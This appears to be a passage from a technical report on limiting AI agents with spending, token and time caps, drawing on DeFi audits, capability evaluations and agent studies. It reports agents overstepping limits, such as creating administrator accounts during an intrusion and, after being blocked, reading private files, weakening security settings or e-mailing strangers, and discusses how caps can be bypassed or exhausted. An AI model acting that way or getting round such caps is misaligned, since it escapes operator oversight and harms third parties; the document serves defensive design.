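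Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maximum is $5 million and the limit refills at $10 million a day. An attacker takes over the relayer at noon, when the full allowance is available, and the freezer stops it at 6 p.m. The attacker can move $5 million at once and $2.5 million more as the limit refills, or $7.5 million altogether. Spark's loss depends on slippage, the gap between the fair value of what it trades away and the value of what it gets back. If the contracts reject any trade with more than 0.5% slippage, the attacker can destroy at most 0.5% of $7.5 million, or $37,500.

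| Time until the freeze | Most that can move | Loss at 0.5% slippage | Loss at 5% slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5.42 million | $27,083 | $270,833 |
| 6 hours | $7.5 million | $37,500 | $375,000 |
| 24 hours | $15 million | $75,000 | $750,000 |
| 58 hours | $29.17 million | $145,833 | $1,458,333 |

The last row uses the length of the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Even with a response that slow, the loss at 0.5% slippage is smaller than the loss from a one-hour attack at 5%. Without a limit on slippage, an attacker could trade at any price, and the loss could approach the full amount moved.

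The attacker could cause this loss with $500,000 instead of $7.5 million by trading it back and forth fifteen times and losing up to 0.5% on each trade. According to Spark's documents, its governing body should allow for such repeated trades when it sets the limits.

The calculation also assumes that only time refills the limit, but Spark's controller can increase a limit after some operations as well as reduce it. If a trade in one direction restored the allowance for the reverse trade, an attacker could repeat the pair indefinitely. The limit would then cap only the net amount moved, while the losses kept adding up. This is harmless if the round trip loses no money, but otherwise an auditor has to check what restores the allowance.

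Spark also relies on other companies to enforce part of the bound. According to its documents, it trusts Ethena, which issues a dollar-linked currency called USDe, to refuse orders with more than 0.5% slippage. Even a perfect slippage check covers only the price at the time of the trade. An attacker could deposit $7.5 million at a fair price in the riskiest approved market, and Spark could lose all of it if that market failed the next week. For this reason, the documents say that the governing body should set each limit according to how much risk it will accept from that protocol.

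One attack on Spark uses very little of the limit. Converting Ethena's savings token back into USDe involves a waiting period, and each new request restarts the wait for everything already in the queue. A hostile relayer could keep making tiny requests and lock up the queued money for as long as it kept control. Spark's remedy is to freeze the controller and appoint another relayer.

### What auditors found in the code

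In *Spark ALM Controller Security Review*, M4rio.eth and Martins (2024) found that a single limit covered transfers of the dollar-linked currency USDC to all other networks, so a relayer could send the whole allowance to the riskiest one. Spark's developers fixed this with a separate limit for each destination.

Grove, another protocol, runs a modified copy of Spark's code. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Grove ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that the slippage check did nothing useful in a new part of this copy, which let the relayer trade on Uniswap, an automated exchange. The check compared the minimum the relayer had asked for with what the trade returned, when it should have compared what the trade returned with what the relayer had put in. Suppose the relayer traded $1 million in a market where an attacker had distorted the price, and received $100,000. With a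 0.5% slippage limit, the check required only that the relayer had asked for at least $99,500, so a hostile relayer could lose $900,000 and still pass.

ChainSecurity rated this the most serious finding of the review, and Grove had also noticed it independently. In the $7.5 million example, such a fault would have left the limit on movement in place, but the $37,500 loss figure would no longer have been justified. Grove now checks trades and deposits against an average of recent market prices.

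Grove chose not to add this check to the relayer's withdrawals from exchange pools because it thought it was more likely to need a fast exit in a crisis than to face a hostile relayer abusing them. ChainSecurity counts the finding as resolved but records that this exception conflicts with Grove's stated trust model, in which the relayer cannot extract value. Anyone calculating a maximum loss for Grove would need a separate, higher figure for these withdrawals.

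The same review found that the code could count a deposit against the wrong pool's limit, and Grove corrected this too. When the relayer added money to an existing position, it named a pool, and the code counted the deposit against that pool's limit without checking that the position was in that pool. If one pool had a limit of $1 million and another had a limit of $100,000, a hostile relayer could have put $1.1 million into the second by naming the first pool for $1 million of it.

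A freeze may not stop every payment either. To buy USDe, the relayer approves a sum that Ethena collects later, and Ethena can still collect it after the freezer has removed the relayer. The sum counts toward the rate limit when it is approved, so late collection does not add to the $7.5 million. But if an attacker also controlled the Ethena accounts that submit orders, the attacker could take the whole approved sum at a bad price for the relayer.

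ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Permissionless SLL Withdrawals Smart Contracts* (August 2026) reviewed an emergency exit for Spark's savers. Spark invests most of their deposits, so a large withdrawal may exceed the cash in a savings vault, the contract that holds one type of deposit. The planning program normally moves money back to cover the shortfall. The new contract lets any saver trigger that transfer when the program is offline.

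The money comes from a pool that serves the whole Liquidity Layer. The vault itself calculates how much the saver's shares are worth, and nothing compares that amount with what the pool owes the vault. If a faulty upgrade made a vault overstate its obligations, savers could withdraw money that did not belong to that vault. ChainSecurity calls the rate limits the "only technical bound" on this route, though it also lists a ceiling on the value of each share. At the time of the review, Spark had set the limits on these transfers to unlimited for all four vaults. ChainSecurity expected Spark to lower them before deploying the contract, and judged the code highly secure if Spark configured it correctly.

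This review found that each of the four vaults has its own limit, but no limit covers them together. If each could draw $5 million, the pool could lose $20 million before any limit refilled. The 2024 review had found the opposite problem, a total limit without separate limits for each destination, and a reliable bound needs both kinds.

### What a spending cap does not count

An agent can promise to pay later. If the purchasing agent subscribes to a parts catalogue for $50 a month with a one-year minimum term, the payment meter records $50, but the company owes $600. Dakota's scheme subtracts payments scheduled through its own system, and AP2 adds a payment to the running total as soon as the checking company approves it, but neither can count a contract the agent accepts by e-mail. The company could send every contract to a staff member for signature, or tell suppliers in writing that the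 agent has no authority to sign.

Borrowing lets an agent lose more than it pays in. Suppose a trading agent borrows shares and sells them for $1,000, expecting the price to fall. The price triples instead, and the agent has to buy the shares back for $3,000, a loss of $2,000. Coinbase exempts orders that close a position from its limits. Under such a rule, only the first $1,000 order would count. The exemption is sensible, since blocking the purchase would leave the agent exposed to a further rise, but with it, a cap on orders does not cap trading losses. To limit those losses, the operator would have to forbid borrowing or limit the size of the position.

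A similar problem arises when an agent can create or borrow the money it moves. Spark's relayer can mint USDS, another dollar-linked currency, so only the rate limit on minting, not its starting balance, limits how much it can move.

The final charge can exceed the approved amount. A hotel might obtain approval for $200 and charge $260 when the guest leaves. If the payment system accepts the larger charge, it exceeds the purchasing agent's $200 limit by $60, and the daily total is also wrong unless somebody corrects it. Grove has accepted a related risk. When the relayer asks to withdraw from a platform called Centrifuge, the code counts an estimate at the current exchange rate against the limit. The rate may change before Centrifuge completes the withdrawal, so the amount counted may not match the amount withdrawn. Some digital currencies might also deduct more than the sender specified,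 and ChainSecurity advises Grove not to support them.

Spark counts its limits in units of each currency, not in dollars. For a currency tied to the dollar, the difference is usually small. But one of the four savings vaults holds a form of ether, whose price changes. A limit of 1,000 ether allows $2 million to move when ether costs $2,000, and $4 million if the price doubles. Setting the limit in dollars would avoid this, but the contract would need a source of current prices, and an attacker who could make ether's price appear lower could move more of it.

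Finally, a spending limit restricts only the payer's money, so other people can still lose theirs. ChainSecurity points out that a hostile saver could use up the shared allowance on Spark's emergency exit just before someone else tried to withdraw. The second withdrawal would fail, and the attack would cost the saver only a fixed penalty and a network fee. A hostile relayer could do more damage in an ordinary lending market. If the market has $8 million available for withdrawal and the relayer takes out $7.5 million of Spark's deposits at a fair price, Spark loses nothing, but other lenders can withdraw only $500,000 until borrowers repay or somebody deposits more. The purchasing agent could harm outsiders with just $40 by buying an advertisement that falsely accuses a competitor of selling dangerous parts.

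## Compute, token and time budgets as limits on what an agent can achieve

Token and time budgets don't set a maximum loss the way a spending cap does, because nobody can put a figure on the damage done by one model token or one minute of running time. But a small enough budget might keep an agent from completing harmful tasks that take a lot of work. Taking over a company's network, for example, may require dozens of steps, and the agent will fail if its tokens or time run out first. Such budgets don't prevent harms that take little work, such as deleting a database with a single command.

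Unlike a spending cap, a limit on compute, tokens or time protects people only if the model can't do the harmful task within it, which only tests can establish. METR (2026) defines a suitable measure, the smallest expenditure at which an agent reaches a chosen score. In a safety argument, that score would be the highest success rate the operator will tolerate on the harmful task or a close imitation of it. The operator then has to set the limit well below the measured expenditure, because a later model may need less and an attacker may know better methods than the testers. If every test run fails, the testers have no measured expenditure on which to base the limit.

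### How success grows with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this relation on simulated computer networks. In one, The Last Ones, an agent must complete 32 steps to get from a first survey of a corporate network to full control of it, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network that no model had finished before.

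AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would therefore have prevented every complete takeover in these tests. It would not have prevented all harm, because agents complete more steps as they spend more tokens, and an intruder halfway through may already have reached valuable data. A real takeover might need more tokens, since the simulated networks have no active defenders, or fewer if the agent already holds useful passwords.

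Thirty million tokens can cost little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests of models released up to November 2025 on narrower cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. The purchasing agent's $20 a day for model charges would have paid for an average run.

In those tests, success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, each doubling adds a little over five percentage points, so halving the limit from 50 million to 25 million would lower the success rate only to about 25%. An operator would have to cut the budget by a large factor to lower the success rate substantially.

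The argument is more plausible for long projects. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. But individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for cybersecurity and software engineering.

Larger budgets do not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain on a set of medical questions when the budget rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, but on the cybersecurity tasks all ten models were still improving at 50 million. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that agents training other models made most of their gains early. On one set of school maths problems, about 90% of the improvement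 came in the first half of the budget. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy but did not find a better one. A cap gives little protection in such cases, because an agent that starts with the right strategy might succeed on a small budget.

### What failures at a given budget prove

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives unusually detailed figures on what it costs for an agent to succeed at a task, in this case a harmless one. Epoch AI tested five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that software could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other models solved none. After further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra had solved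 five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Getting past the $300 limit takes less money than the total spending suggests, because most of that total went on failed runs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists 14 successful runs. The cheapest success on each of the five problems cost between $47 and $617, and those five runs together cost $1,586.

| Limit per run | Successful runs that cost less | Problems solved |
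|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 1 |
| $100 | 2 | 1 |
| $300 | 10 | 2 |
| $700 | 13 | 5 |

These counts assume that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. It might have paced itself differently, since it could check its remaining budget.

Costs also varied widely on a single problem. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. Four of the six runs cost less than $200, so a $200 limit would not have stopped them, though someone who had seen only the $271 run might have expected it to. The cheapest success in a few runs is therefore a poor guide to the lowest cost possible.

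A few failures at the budget itself are weak evidence that an agent cannot succeed within it. After ten independent failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. At $10 a run, those runs would cost $3,000 for one task, one model and one method.

A change of method can also turn failures into successes. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple techniques, such as letting a model submit another answer after its first. This alone raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 17 percentage points. Epoch AI's older comparison, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, reports that a system with web search solved 14 maths problems that no other system in the comparison had solved. The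 Erdős runs had no internet access, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that writing a machine-checkable proof may cost more than finding the argument.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. These may have cost far more than $300 each, so they show how quickly a list of failures goes out of date, but not that the limit was ineffective.

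### Splitting the work across runs

A limit on each run does little if the number of runs is unlimited. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt was one in three, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 87%. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that a single run keeps improving up to 100 million tokens, but its gains shrink until it improves no faster than a series of separate attempts would. Past that point, someone with a large total budget loses little by dividing it into shorter runs.

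Fresh attempts help less when each step depends on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among parallel attempts worked least well on tasks where the agent makes lasting changes to a system. But an agent can save its notes, code and stolen passwords for the next run. The long runs in their experiments relied on a similar method, in which the model summarized its earlier work whenever the record of the run passed 130,000 tokens, then continued from the summary. Agents can also share one job, as they did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

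A budget that counts every run and every helper still covers only the operator's own system. Someone misusing the purchasing agent could plan an attack with another model and use the agent only for the last few steps.

Searches are especially easy to split because each attempt is independent. In a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had agents look for exploitable flaws in smart contracts, working only in simulation. GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts once each, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract and $3,476 in total. It found two flaws worth $3,694 in simulated funds. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 in computing and returned $1,847, a profit of $109 per flaw.

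A limit of $5 per run would probably have made little difference to this search, since the average run cost a quarter of that. A total limit of $500 would have paid for runs on about 410 contracts. If the agent had chosen them at random, the chance of including at least one of the two flawed contracts would have been about 27%.

The search yielded about $1.06 of simulated theft per dollar of computing, but multiplying this ratio by a budget doesn't give the maximum possible harm. For a $500 budget the result would be $530, and the two flaws were each worth more than that on average. The loss depends mainly on how much money a contract holds. In a separate test on contracts that real attackers had already exploited, the agents' simulated takings reached $4.6 million, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the total value. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the amount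 taken and any measure of complexity they tried, so a tight budget may rule out difficult thefts but still allow easy ones that can be just as large.

### Why a fixed budget weakens over time

A fixed dollar budget buys more work as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. If that continues, in two years $10 will buy work that would cost $250 to $1,000 today. To remain equally strict, a $10 limit would have to fall to between 10 and 40 cents.

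Prices fall at very different rates. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and used more tokens. New capabilities therefore tend to be expensive when they first appear and become cheap later. The study did not measure harmful tasks, but a low dollar cap may keep a dangerous new capability out of reach at first and then stop doing so as prices fall, even if nobody changes the cap.

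Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower decline. At constant quality, the list price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, which would let $10 buy less than three times as much after two years. But the cost of a harmful task also depends on how many tokens it takes. In August 2026, Zhu published a finding on the price per completed task, then withdrew it in a November revision because the data did not establish it. The revised estimates include both rises and falls, and all are consistent with no change.

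This uncertainty doesn't justify leaving a cap unchanged. Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and applied them to all the earlier months, so the estimates can't show whether a model came to use fewer tokens. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind a rival estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of a given level of performance fell about thirteenfold a year. Zhu accepts that the data can't test that estimate. Redwood Research capped AI spending at fractions of human cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second, and found that the length of task models could complete grew just as fast.

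A token cap weakens when models need fewer tokens for the same task, but price changes do not affect it. A dollar cap is affected by both, because the cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that a score of about 27% on a hard maths test took 43 million tokens in April 2025, and that by December a newer model needed only 5 million. The cost fell by a factor of only about three, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. Over those eight months, a token cap would have weakened almost three times as much as a dollar cap. If a provider halved the price of an unchanged model, only the dollar cap would weaken.

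The cybersecurity results show that a fixed token cap can become a much weaker limit as models improve. AISI has kept one series of tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. Under this cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete with 80% reliability tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months later, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, but a safety argument based on the September results would have failed by April even though the cap had not changed.

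Dollar caps also depend on a correct price list. Epoch AI's software charged Astra's use at an older model's prices, so runs that stopped at the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. Time limits constrain an agent less when a provider runs the same model faster or the agent divides the work among helpers. The 72-hour limit did not cause Astra's failures on the Erdős problems, since every failed run in the main test reached the dollar cap first.

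An operator could allow for these changes by setting the cap at

B = x / (m × fᵗ)

Here x is the spending at which tests found an intolerable success rate, m is a safety margin for better methods and lucky runs, f is the factor by which the required spending falls each year, and t is the number of years until the next review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x is $1,000, m is 10 and f is 10. If the operator reviews the cap every six months, the cap can be about $32. If the next review is two years away, the cap has to be $1, which would not have covered the $1.83 market report in Avilla's demonstration.

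## How limits are enforced, and what happens when one is reached

An agent with a budget of $32 may spend $40, because the meter often records the cost of a call only after the call has finished. An estimate of the maximum harm has to include this excess, whose size depends on how the meter works. The operator also has to consider what the agent will do when the meter blocks a request, since some agents respond to an obstacle by doing something worse.

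### One request through the meter

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $19.20 of its $20 daily budget for model charges and now needs the model to compare three long quotations for a pump. A well-designed meter first estimates the most this call could cost. It counts the tokens in the request, say 100,000, and adds the maximum reply length the operator allows, say 10,000 tokens. At invented prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written, the call can cost at most $0.45.

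The meter then reserves $0.45 of the remaining $0.80, which leaves $0.35. If a helper requests a similar call at this point, the meter blocks it. The first call goes ahead, and the model's reply is only 2,000 tokens long. The provider reports this length, and the meter records a cost of $0.33 and releases the unused $0.12. The day's total is now $19.53, and the helper can make its call with the remaining $0.47.

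*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that handles every model call and tool call. The gateway reserves tokens for each call in one indivisible step, so two calls cannot claim the same tokens. If the connection breaks and it is unclear whether a call went through, the gateway keeps the reservation and does not blindly resend the request. This precaution matters even more for payments, because a repeated request could buy the same item twice.

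In simplified form, the gateway's ledger always satisfies

H = S + P + A

Here H is the cap on tokens for the whole run, S is the number already used, P is the number reserved for calls in progress, and A is the number still available. None of these can be negative, so S cannot exceed H.

The proof requires that no call uses more than its reservation, so the token count must be accurate and the provider must enforce the maximum reply length. If a provider's report shows that a call exceeded its reservation, the gateway ends the run, but Chen and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not cover that run. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the gateway and that the agent cannot bypass it.

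An operator can easily break that last assumption by accident. If the purchasing agent can read the company's payment password in a shared file, it may be able to pay suppliers without going through the meter. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage servers. Separate programs hold the passwords, and the network gives the agent no direct route to the servers' controls. The controls also check each request themselves, in case the agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. The paper reports no measurements, so the design still needs testing.

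### How far spending can exceed the budget

A simpler meter adds up the costs it has recorded and allows another call whenever the total is below the budget. With $19.20 recorded, it would have let both the agent and its helper make their $0.45 calls, and the total could have reached $20.10. *Agent Contracts* traces this problem to providers, which report a call's full token use only after the call returns. Some providers now send running counts during a call, but according to the paper they do not let customers reserve tokens.

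The largest possible overshoot follows from a short calculation. Let B be the budget, k the largest number of calls that can run at once, and c the cost of the dearest possible call. When the meter allows the last call, the recorded total is still below B. At most k calls are then in progress, including the new one, and each can add at most c. Therefore

total spending < B + kc

With a $20 budget, ten simultaneous calls and a maximum of $0.45 per call, spending stays below $24.50. If nothing limits the number of helpers, there is no maximum on simultaneous calls, or on how far spending can exceed the budget.

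This matters more for payments. Suppose the payment service checks only whether the total of completed purchases is below the daily limit, and does not reserve money for purchases in progress. If the purchasing agent had already spent $999, it could submit five purchases of $200 at once and the service would approve them all, for a total of $1,999. The agent would have kept to its $200 limit per purchase but spent almost twice its daily limit.

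Billing delay adds a third term. If costs appear in the records D hours late, the meter also misses calls that finished during those hours. If the agents can together spend at most r dollars an hour, the bound becomes

total spending < B + kc + rD

Suppose the ten helpers can spend $20 an hour between them and the provider updates its bill every four hours. The delay can add up to $80 of spending, so the $20 budget guarantees only that spending stays below $104.50. An operator who has to rely on a slow bill can set a lower budget to allow for the delay, but that won't work here because the possible excess is larger than the whole budget. It would be safer to count the calls at a gateway and use the bill only to check the count.

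The most expensive call can also cost far more than a typical one. The cybersecurity news site SC Media quotes an example from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, in which each turn of a conversation costs about $0.001 at first and about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the model has to process a growing record. If the cost rises steadily, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total, whereas an estimate based on the price of the first turn would be $0.10.

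Reserving the maximum cost avoids the overshoot but ties up money. Ten calls that each reserve $0.45 take $4.50 out of the budget while they run, even if they cost only $3.30 in total. Other calls may have to wait or fail while there is still money left. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a spending cap that supports a safety argument.

### Budgets for helpers

*Agent Contracts* requires that the budgets an agent gives to helpers it starts never add up to more than its own. The purchasing agent could give three helpers $5 each from its $20 and keep the other $5. A helper could divide its $5 among further helpers, but the total would remain $20 however many levels there were. The paper suggests holding back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and returning helpers' unused money to a common pool.

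The rule limits the budgets that agents hand out rather than what they spend. In one experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, with budgets totalling at most 100,000 tokens per topic. The paper reports no violations in the 50 runs, but in one run an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If all three agents had exceeded their budgets by the same proportion, they could have used 140,000 tokens without breaking the rule. The total therefore has to include each agent's possible overshoot.

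In another of the paper's experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. With limits, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90% fewer than the 34,606 they used without limits. They solved 52.9% of the problems with limits and 60.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

But the pairs with limits received running updates on their remaining budget and could make only three attempts at a problem, while the others could make six. The cap of 50,000 tokens probably had no direct effect, because the variance reported in the paper implies that no run with limits used more than about 30,000. The experiment therefore suggests that fewer attempts and regular reminders save tokens, but it doesn't test a hard limit on tokens.

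Reminding an agent of its budget is not enough to establish the maximum harm it can do. The paper cites earlier research in which language models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their prompts.

### Alerts and hard limits

*Agent Contracts* describes a case from late 2025 in which an engineering team ran four research agents without a budget or cost monitoring. Two of the agents began asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days. The team discovered this when it received a bill for $47,000. If the cost was spread evenly, the agents were spending about $178 an hour, and a hard limit of $500 would have stopped them within three hours.

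An alert at $500 would have helped only if somebody had read it and acted. If it had arrived late on Friday and nobody had read it until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the bill would have exceeded $11,000 at the same rate. Alerts are still a useful supplement to hard limits because they give the operator a chance to find the fault before a limit interrupts legitimate work.

All eight agent frameworks that *Agent Contracts* compares offer a round limit, a time-out and at least partial support for token limits. An operator still has to choose suitable limits and check that they apply to every agent.

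SC Media describes a simulation in which the security company Forcepoint compared an agent with and without such controls. The agent, a research assistant, consulted a source that an attacker had designed to keep suggesting further topics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow related topics, and an automatic stop if the number of tasks grew suddenly, it made one call and spent $0.02.

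Forcepoint chose both the $0.02 price per call and the 500-call cut-off for the demonstration, so the 500-fold difference does not measure how much limits save in practice. The company had not yet seen this attack in a real system. Stopping after one call also has a drawback, since the agent has probably not done much research by then.

Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who wrote up the simulation, thinks deciding who is responsible is harder than building the controls. Security teams rarely watch cloud bills, and finance departments rarely examine how an agent works. An alert about unusual spending may therefore go to someone who cannot tell whether the cause is a fault, an attack or a busy week.

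A trading accident in 2012 shows how limits can fail even at a firm with a large risk department. On August 1, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In a 2013 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the unwanted shares had built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected this account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so exceeding the limit did not stop the orders. The firm relied on its staff to notice the problem and work out what to do.

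A company can test for this fault by submitting a harmless request that exceeds the limit. If the purchasing agent's payment service accepts a test order for $201, the service is not enforcing the $200 limit shown on the settings page.

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, went to a program that began selling the shares in portions. The trader had seen a pop-up window of warnings but was able to override it without reading them all. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold shares worth $1.4 billion.

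The UK's Financial Conduct Authority concluded in 2024 that Citigroup had lacked a hard limit that would have rejected the whole order. A warning that someone can override does not reduce the maximum possible harm, though it may reduce the expected loss.

### Who can raise a cap

A hard limit is also weaker if someone can easily change it. Suppose any buyer in the workshop can raise the purchasing agent's daily limit from $1,000 to $5,000. The agent could e-mail a buyer to say it urgently needs a larger limit, and the buyer might agree without checking. The worst case is then $5,000 a day. To keep the worst case at $1,000, the company could require approval from a second person who checks the purchases directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them.

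An agent must not be able to change its own limit. Leaving the setting out of its tools is not enough, because an agent with broad access may find another way to change it. During the 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts in the company's own systems. Podala Narasimha's sample policy forbids agents from changing programs running in the parts of the system that host the agents or control the servers.

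Some thresholds rise automatically. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system that compares an agent's activity with that of earlier agents on similar tasks. When the agent exceeds a threshold, such as its expected number of tool calls, the system asks it to reconsider and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. A threshold of 20 calls would rise to 30, then to 45, and after six interruptions to about 228. Raising the threshold lets the system make the agent reconsider without interrupting it constantly, but it also means that the original 20 would be the wrong number to use for N. By contrast, the system blocks any call that would break a limit the user stated in the request.

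Restarting an agent can have the same effect as raising its cap if each restart brings a new budget. In the system of Chen and colleagues, each part of a task receives its ordinary budget only once, and restarting or renaming the agent does not renew it. Interrupted work can draw on a separate recovery fund, but the operator sets its size and the number of recovery attempts before the run begins. The fund is part of the overall cap H, so using it does not change the maximum.

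A safety argument should therefore state the highest value a cap can reach and explain who or what can raise the cap. An auditor who sees only that the cap is currently $1,000 cannot tell whether it can be set higher.

### Unfinished work and deliberate exhaustion

A cap can itself cause harm by stopping an agent halfway through a task. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports complaints from users that much of their token allowance goes on replies cut short by a usage limit. The complaints it describes include no measurements of this waste. The loss is usually small for a chat or a draft report, since the user can continue later or start again.

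It can be larger when the steps depend on each other. The purchasing agent might cancel an order for valves because it has found a cheaper supplier, then reach its daily spending limit before placing the new order. The workshop would be left without valves, even though the agent's payments had lost the company no money. The agent could avoid this by placing the new order first. The meter could also reserve money for the replacement before allowing the cancellation, although it would need information linking the two steps.

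Tight time limits can have a similar effect. In *Agent Contracts*, a model worked on 50 logic puzzles under three settings. With 30 seconds per puzzle and no extended reasoning, it ran out of time on 26% of them. With 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning, it ran out of time on 10%, and its success rate rose from 70% to 86%. These two settings also differed in the amount of reasoning, so the time limit alone may not explain the gap.

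A shared budget also lets one person stop everyone else's work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a student who accidentally used up the token budget for an entire course. Someone could do this on purpose, and a hard limit would make it easier because the service stops as soon as the budget runs out. A separate limit for each user would restrict how much one person can use.

An outsider may be able to drive up an agent's token use without an account, by controlling some of the information the agent receives from its tools. Chen and colleagues tested three such attacks: adding useless text that the agent must process again, at added cost, at every later step; returning one enormous result; and repeatedly reporting errors so that the agent tries again. Using Alibaba's Qwen model, they tested an ordinary agent and one behind their gateway on tasks such as helping airline and telephone customers.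 Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens on average.

The gateway was most effective against very large results. With the largest, the ordinary agent used 912,800 tokens on average, while the agent behind the gateway used about 211,000 and completed only slightly fewer tasks. The gateway made much less difference to token use when errors were repeated. At the highest intensity of repeated errors, the ordinary agent used 218,300 tokens and the other used 207,200.

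The attack with useless text shows how protecting an operator's budget can harm its customers. When the attack was most intense, the gateway reduced average use from 274,700 tokens to 212,800, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 57% to 43%.

Much of the remaining success depended on the recovery fund. Across all intensities of the three attacks, the agent behind the gateway completed 55–64% of its tasks with the fund, but only 21–31% without it. The agent used less than 40% of the fund. This is good evidence that an operator should reserve part of a budget for finishing interrupted work. It also suggests how much damage an attacker could do to a service that stops when its ordinary budget runs out.

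The purchasing agent's $20 cap on model charges does not limit this kind of loss. If a hostile supplier's web page uses up the $20 every morning, the agent orders nothing for the rest of the day. The provider's bill stays within the cap, but a machine may stand idle for lack of a part. The company would have to estimate that loss separately and include it in U, the harm that no meter counts. It could reduce the loss by having a person take over urgent orders whenever the agent stops.

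### What agents do after a refusal

The cap an agent reaches determines what it can still do. If the purchasing agent runs out of money for model calls, it can no longer choose any actions. But if the payment service refuses a purchase, the agent can still send e-mails and edit the orders database. It might then ask the supplier to deliver on credit, which would defeat the purpose of the payment limit.

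In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond when an ordinary error blocks them and nobody is trying to mislead them. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page, and simulated seven kinds of error. These included missing files, missing permissions and a website that refused requests because it had received too many.

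In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (65%), the agent showed unsafe behaviour that the study graded as medium or high in severity, such as reading private files unrelated to the task, weakening security settings or contacting strangers. In one run, after a website repeatedly refused a request for a dataset, the agent found the owner's e-mail address and sent an unsolicited message through a simulated e-mail tool. In 406 successful runs without errors, the study found only one unsafe behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, so the errors appear to have caused most of the unsafe behaviour.

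The study counted unsafe actions that agents planned or attempted as well as those they completed. The language model that graded the runs agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the labels for types of behaviour, but a second model agreed with it about whether a run contained unsafe behaviour in only 82% of a sample of 150 runs. Only one of the seven kinds of error was a rate limit, so the 65% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave when they reach one.

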